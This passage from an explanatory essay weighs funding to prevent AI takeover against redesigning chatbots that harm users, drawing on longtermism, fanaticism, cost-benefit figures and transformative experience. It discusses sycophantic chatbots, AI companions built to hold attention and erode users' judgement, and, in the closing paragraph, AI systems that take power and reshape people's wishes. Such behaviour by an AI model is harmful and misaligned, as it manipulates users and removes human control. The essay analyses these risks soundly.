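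The second criticism is a problem for people who are very pessimistic about AI. The more dangerous they think every century will be, the less future they can expect to save by preventing a catastrophe now. To argue that prevention keeps most of its value, they have to expect the risk to fall sharply once humanity gets through the next few decades, perhaps because people will have learned to control AI, or because AI will protect them from other dangers. This might happen, but the claim needs its own evidence.

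They can reply that a small chance of a safe future is enough. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1%. In the safe case humanity lasts another 999 centuries on average, so the 1% chance adds more expected lives than the 99% chance. The table shows how much each harm that B prevents would have to count for B to equal A, if the catastrophe kills everyone and each later century brings ten billion new lives. The last row uses the dialogue's estimate instead.

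| Who counts, and how long humanity lasts | A's effect is one in a million | A's effect is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 0.082 of a life | 0.00082 |
| Future people too, with 20% risk per century | 0.48 | 0.0048 |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Future people too, with 0.1% risk per century | 100 | 1 |
| Ten quadrillion future people | 100,000 | 1,000 |

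Counting future people therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself. In the second row, B could still be the better choice if the harms were grave, or even if they were fairly mild, provided A's effect were small. The table also assumes B helps only current users. If companies kept the better design for fifty years, B would protect many more than 100,000 people, though its effect would have to last a very long time to match the bottom row.

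Someone could also accept the calculation and still not put takeover first. Thornley's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism distinguishes two versions of the view, one about which actions have the most value and one about what we should do. A government might agree that preventing takeover does more good on average and still think it owes more to its own citizens than to people who may never exist.

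### Betting on very small probabilities

In the third row of the table, a 1% chance decides the result. With the same method, a much smaller chance can decide it too if the outcome is big enough. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger asking the philosopher Blaise Pascal for the ten livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will do it. On average, he would gain a hundred happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

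Almost everyone thinks that Pascal has gone wrong, but it is difficult to say where. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that he may not have. Fanaticism here is the view that for any sure gain, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure gain. One of his arguments runs as follows:

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
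2. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better, because the chance is only slightly lower and the prize is vastly larger.
3. Lower the chance again by the same proportion and make the prize vastly larger again, and the new gamble seems better than the last.
4. Repeat this often enough and the chance of saving anyone becomes as small as you like.
5. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

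It takes about 14 million steps to bring the chance below one in a million. To avoid the conclusion, you have to say that at some step no prize, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower chance. Wilkinson admits that many people would rather accept this than fanaticism, and he thinks his later arguments are stronger. One is that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

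He also argues that people handle small probabilities badly, so we should doubt the feeling that Pascal must be wrong. In one study, for example, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about small risks. But the errors he cites mostly involve ignoring chances as large as 1%, and people who make them could still be right to ignore a chance of one in ten quadrillion.

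The philosopher Bradley Monton raises another objection. Long shots are a good policy for someone who can take them repeatedly, but each of us lives only once and won't have time for the rare win. Wilkinson replies that so many people make moral decisions that some of their long shots will eventually succeed. This reply works if the gambles are independent, as when a thousand charities each look for a cure for a different disease. But programmes against AI takeover mostly bet on the same event, so if no takeover was ever coming, none of them will have prevented one.

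Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the case for fanaticism either creates problems only for the less plausible alternatives or creates problems for fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite. If that's right, two reasonable people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to fund a long shot.

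None of this makes programme A a mugging. As Price replied to that charge, the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster aren't tiny, though one programme changes them only by a tiny amount. Anyone who ignored every effect as small as one in a million would have to reject a thousand such programmes one by one, even if together they would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Programme B also involves small chances, since each of its billion users has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being among those it spares.

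The case for work on takeover is closer to the mugging when it depends on enormous numbers of future people. With ten quadrillion of them, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100 billion would be as good as saving 100,000 lives. But nobody could tell such a programme from one that *raised* the chance by the same amount, for example by giving a careless company slightly better tools. The calculation therefore depends on differences that no evidence could reveal, which seems a good reason to distrust it even if fanaticism is true.

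### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also object that governments following the longtermist argument would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for very small reductions in existential risk, which no democracy would accept for long.

They use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that started at about $7 million.

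One estimate of the danger uses Toby Ord's figures for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17%. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

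Shulman and Thornley then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They think these would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, and discounted heavily because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion, of which about 80% would go to Americans already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

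This shows that someone who cares only about people alive today can support a lot of work on catastrophes. It shows less about AI takeover, because the calculation covers the whole set of measures, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On their cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but they don't estimate how much the AI work would lower the risk. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction for the whole set rests on a judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours, and they call the AI risk figures the most speculative of the three.

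The calculation also values only deaths. Ord's 10% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, so counting all of it as the death of at least five billion people overstates the number of deaths. But the calculation leaves out what people would pay to remain in control of their own future.

A government that follows this method should pay for everything worth more than it costs, which might include programme B. The proposed measures cost an average of $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. If B also cost $400 million, that would be $4,000 for each person spared, and B would be worthwhile if each of the billion users would pay 40 cents for their one-in-10,000 chance of benefiting. Most people would probably pay that to avoid a serious harm they could recognise.

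Shulman and Thornley would also count what people are willing to pay for their moral commitments. They say that if Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a future disaster, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Parents and teachers might similarly pay to protect the independence of other people's children.

But willingness to pay is a poor measure of harms that victims don't notice. Users in experiments tend to like sycophantic chatbots. Someone who has come to believe everything his chatbot says about him might pay to keep it as it is, and cost-benefit analysis would count a redesign that made it less sycophantic as a loss to him.

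### Known victims and statistical ones

Cost-benefit analysis treats a death as equally bad whoever dies, but people often don't. Suppose a mining company can afford either to rescue one trapped miner or to buy safety equipment that would save an average of two miners over the coming years. Many people would rescue the trapped miner. Psychologists have looked for the same preference in charitable giving. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave more than twice as much after reading about one named, hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so the effect may be weaker than people once thought.

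Some philosophers think the preference rests on more than sympathy. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. We then compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up benefits across people. One way to do this is to ask what each person stands to gain. Programme A gives everyone a one-in-a-million chance of being saved from death, and programme B gives each user a one-in-10,000 chance of being spared the harm. A user then has the stronger claim if w is more than 0.01, instead of 0.082. The threshold is lower because this version doesn't count the fact that A helps 8.2 billion people and B helps one billion, which is hard to accept when the danger is the death of everybody.

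Unlike the trapped miner, B's beneficiaries are statistical victims too. Nobody knows in advance which 100,000 users the redesign will spare, and probably nobody will know afterwards. B differs from A mainly in that it will almost certainly help somebody. The identifiable victims are people a chatbot has already harmed, such as the Claude users who regretted messages it had drafted for them. A special duty to known victims is a reason to pay for their treatment or compensate them, but a much weaker reason to redesign the product for future users.

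Priorities may also depend on who is causing the harm. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to prevent a harm. On this view, a company whose chatbot is damaging its users' judgement should stop the damage, even if the money needed to do so could do more good in takeover research. A foundation that had no part in the damage doesn't share this duty. Companies that develop dangerous AI systems also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, so by the same principle they should reduce the risk of takeover. Because the principle applies to both dangers, it is more useful for assigning responsibility than for deciding which danger should come first.

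### By whose standard is a changed self worse off?

All these methods need a value for w, and in some cases the technology changes the person who would supply it. A mistaken belief about oneself is still fairly easy to judge, as when a chatbot convinces a man that he is a prophet. A change in values is harder to judge. If a woman who used to prize long evenings with friends comes to prefer her AI companion, she may not have made any factual mistake. Her earlier self would count the change as a loss, perhaps 0.1 of a life, while her present self counts it as a gain. Programme B might then beat A by her earlier values but do harm by her present ones.

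The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it will be like until you have it and it changes what you care about. Her examples include having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, your friends who have already become vampires all say they love it, but they are judging as vampires. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally in such cases by imagining how good each life would be for you. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

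That may suit an adult who decides to become a parent. It is less useful for a child who grows up with an AI companion, because she didn't choose the experience and had no settled values beforehand. A parent who chooses for her can't ask what she would have wanted, and the companion will have helped shape the values behind any answer she gives at twenty.

Philosophers have met a similar problem in people who adjust their wishes to bad circumstances, and whose lack of complaint therefore doesn't show that they are well off. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme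 told them they could expect better.

A lonely man who says he no longer wants human friends may have stopped wanting them because they seem out of reach. If he would want them again once he had a realistic chance of making some, his contentment is weak evidence that his AI companion has done him good. But a man who has several friends and likes the companion more hasn't given up on anything out of reach. Outsiders can easily mistake one case for the other. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised people for dismissing disabled people's reports that their lives go well by calling their preferences adaptive. People who have never confided in a chatbot could make the same mistake about those who do.

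One possible standard is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. The woman with the companion could spend a month without it, learn how its makers designed it to keep her attention, talk to her old friends, and then decide. But the companion may have weakened the judgement she would use to decide. If using a chatbot has made someone dislike criticism, they will probably approve of getting less of it. A month away helps, but it might also change her values back, and it is not obvious why the values she ends up with should settle the question.

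A second standard is how the change came about. We generally respect new values that people acquired through argument, experience or practice, and distrust those that came from deception or pressure. John Christman suggests, roughly, asking whether a person would reject a desire if she considered how she had acquired it. This test doesn't require anyone else to decide which values are correct. But nobody chooses their upbringing, so some influence without consent must be acceptable. Telling people about the influence isn't enough to make it acceptable, since warning labels about sycophancy did not reliably reduce its effect on users. A manipulative process could also occasionally make someone kinder, which would wrong them without leaving them worse off.

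The third is reversibility. A change is less worrying if people can go back, because they can compare the two ways of living and correct a mistake. Companies could make it easy to leave an AI companion, and schools could keep some subjects free of AI so that pupils know what working without it is like. Some of the best changes, such as learning to read, are irreversible, so we can't judge whether a change is good by whether it can be reversed. But irreversibility is a reason for caution when nobody knows whether a change is good.

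A funder who has to choose a value for w could start with the harms that are bad by both the old and the new standards, including deaths, actions that users themselves regret, and the pattern in Kirk and colleagues' companion trial, where some people wanted the AI more while liking it less. If these harms alone are enough to rank B above A, the funder doesn't need to decide who is right about the woman and her friends. If they aren't, the ranking depends on the disputed changes, and the funder should say which standard they used to count those changes.

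People who fear takeover also need such a standard. Programme A counts only deaths, but AI systems might take power and then shape people's wishes so thoroughly that everyone came to like the arrangement. We could still call this a catastrophe, but only by appealing to the values people hold now, to how they would lose those values, or to their inability to go back. Anyone who accepts one of these grounds also has to consider it when a teenager becomes perfectly content with an AI companion designed to keep her using it.
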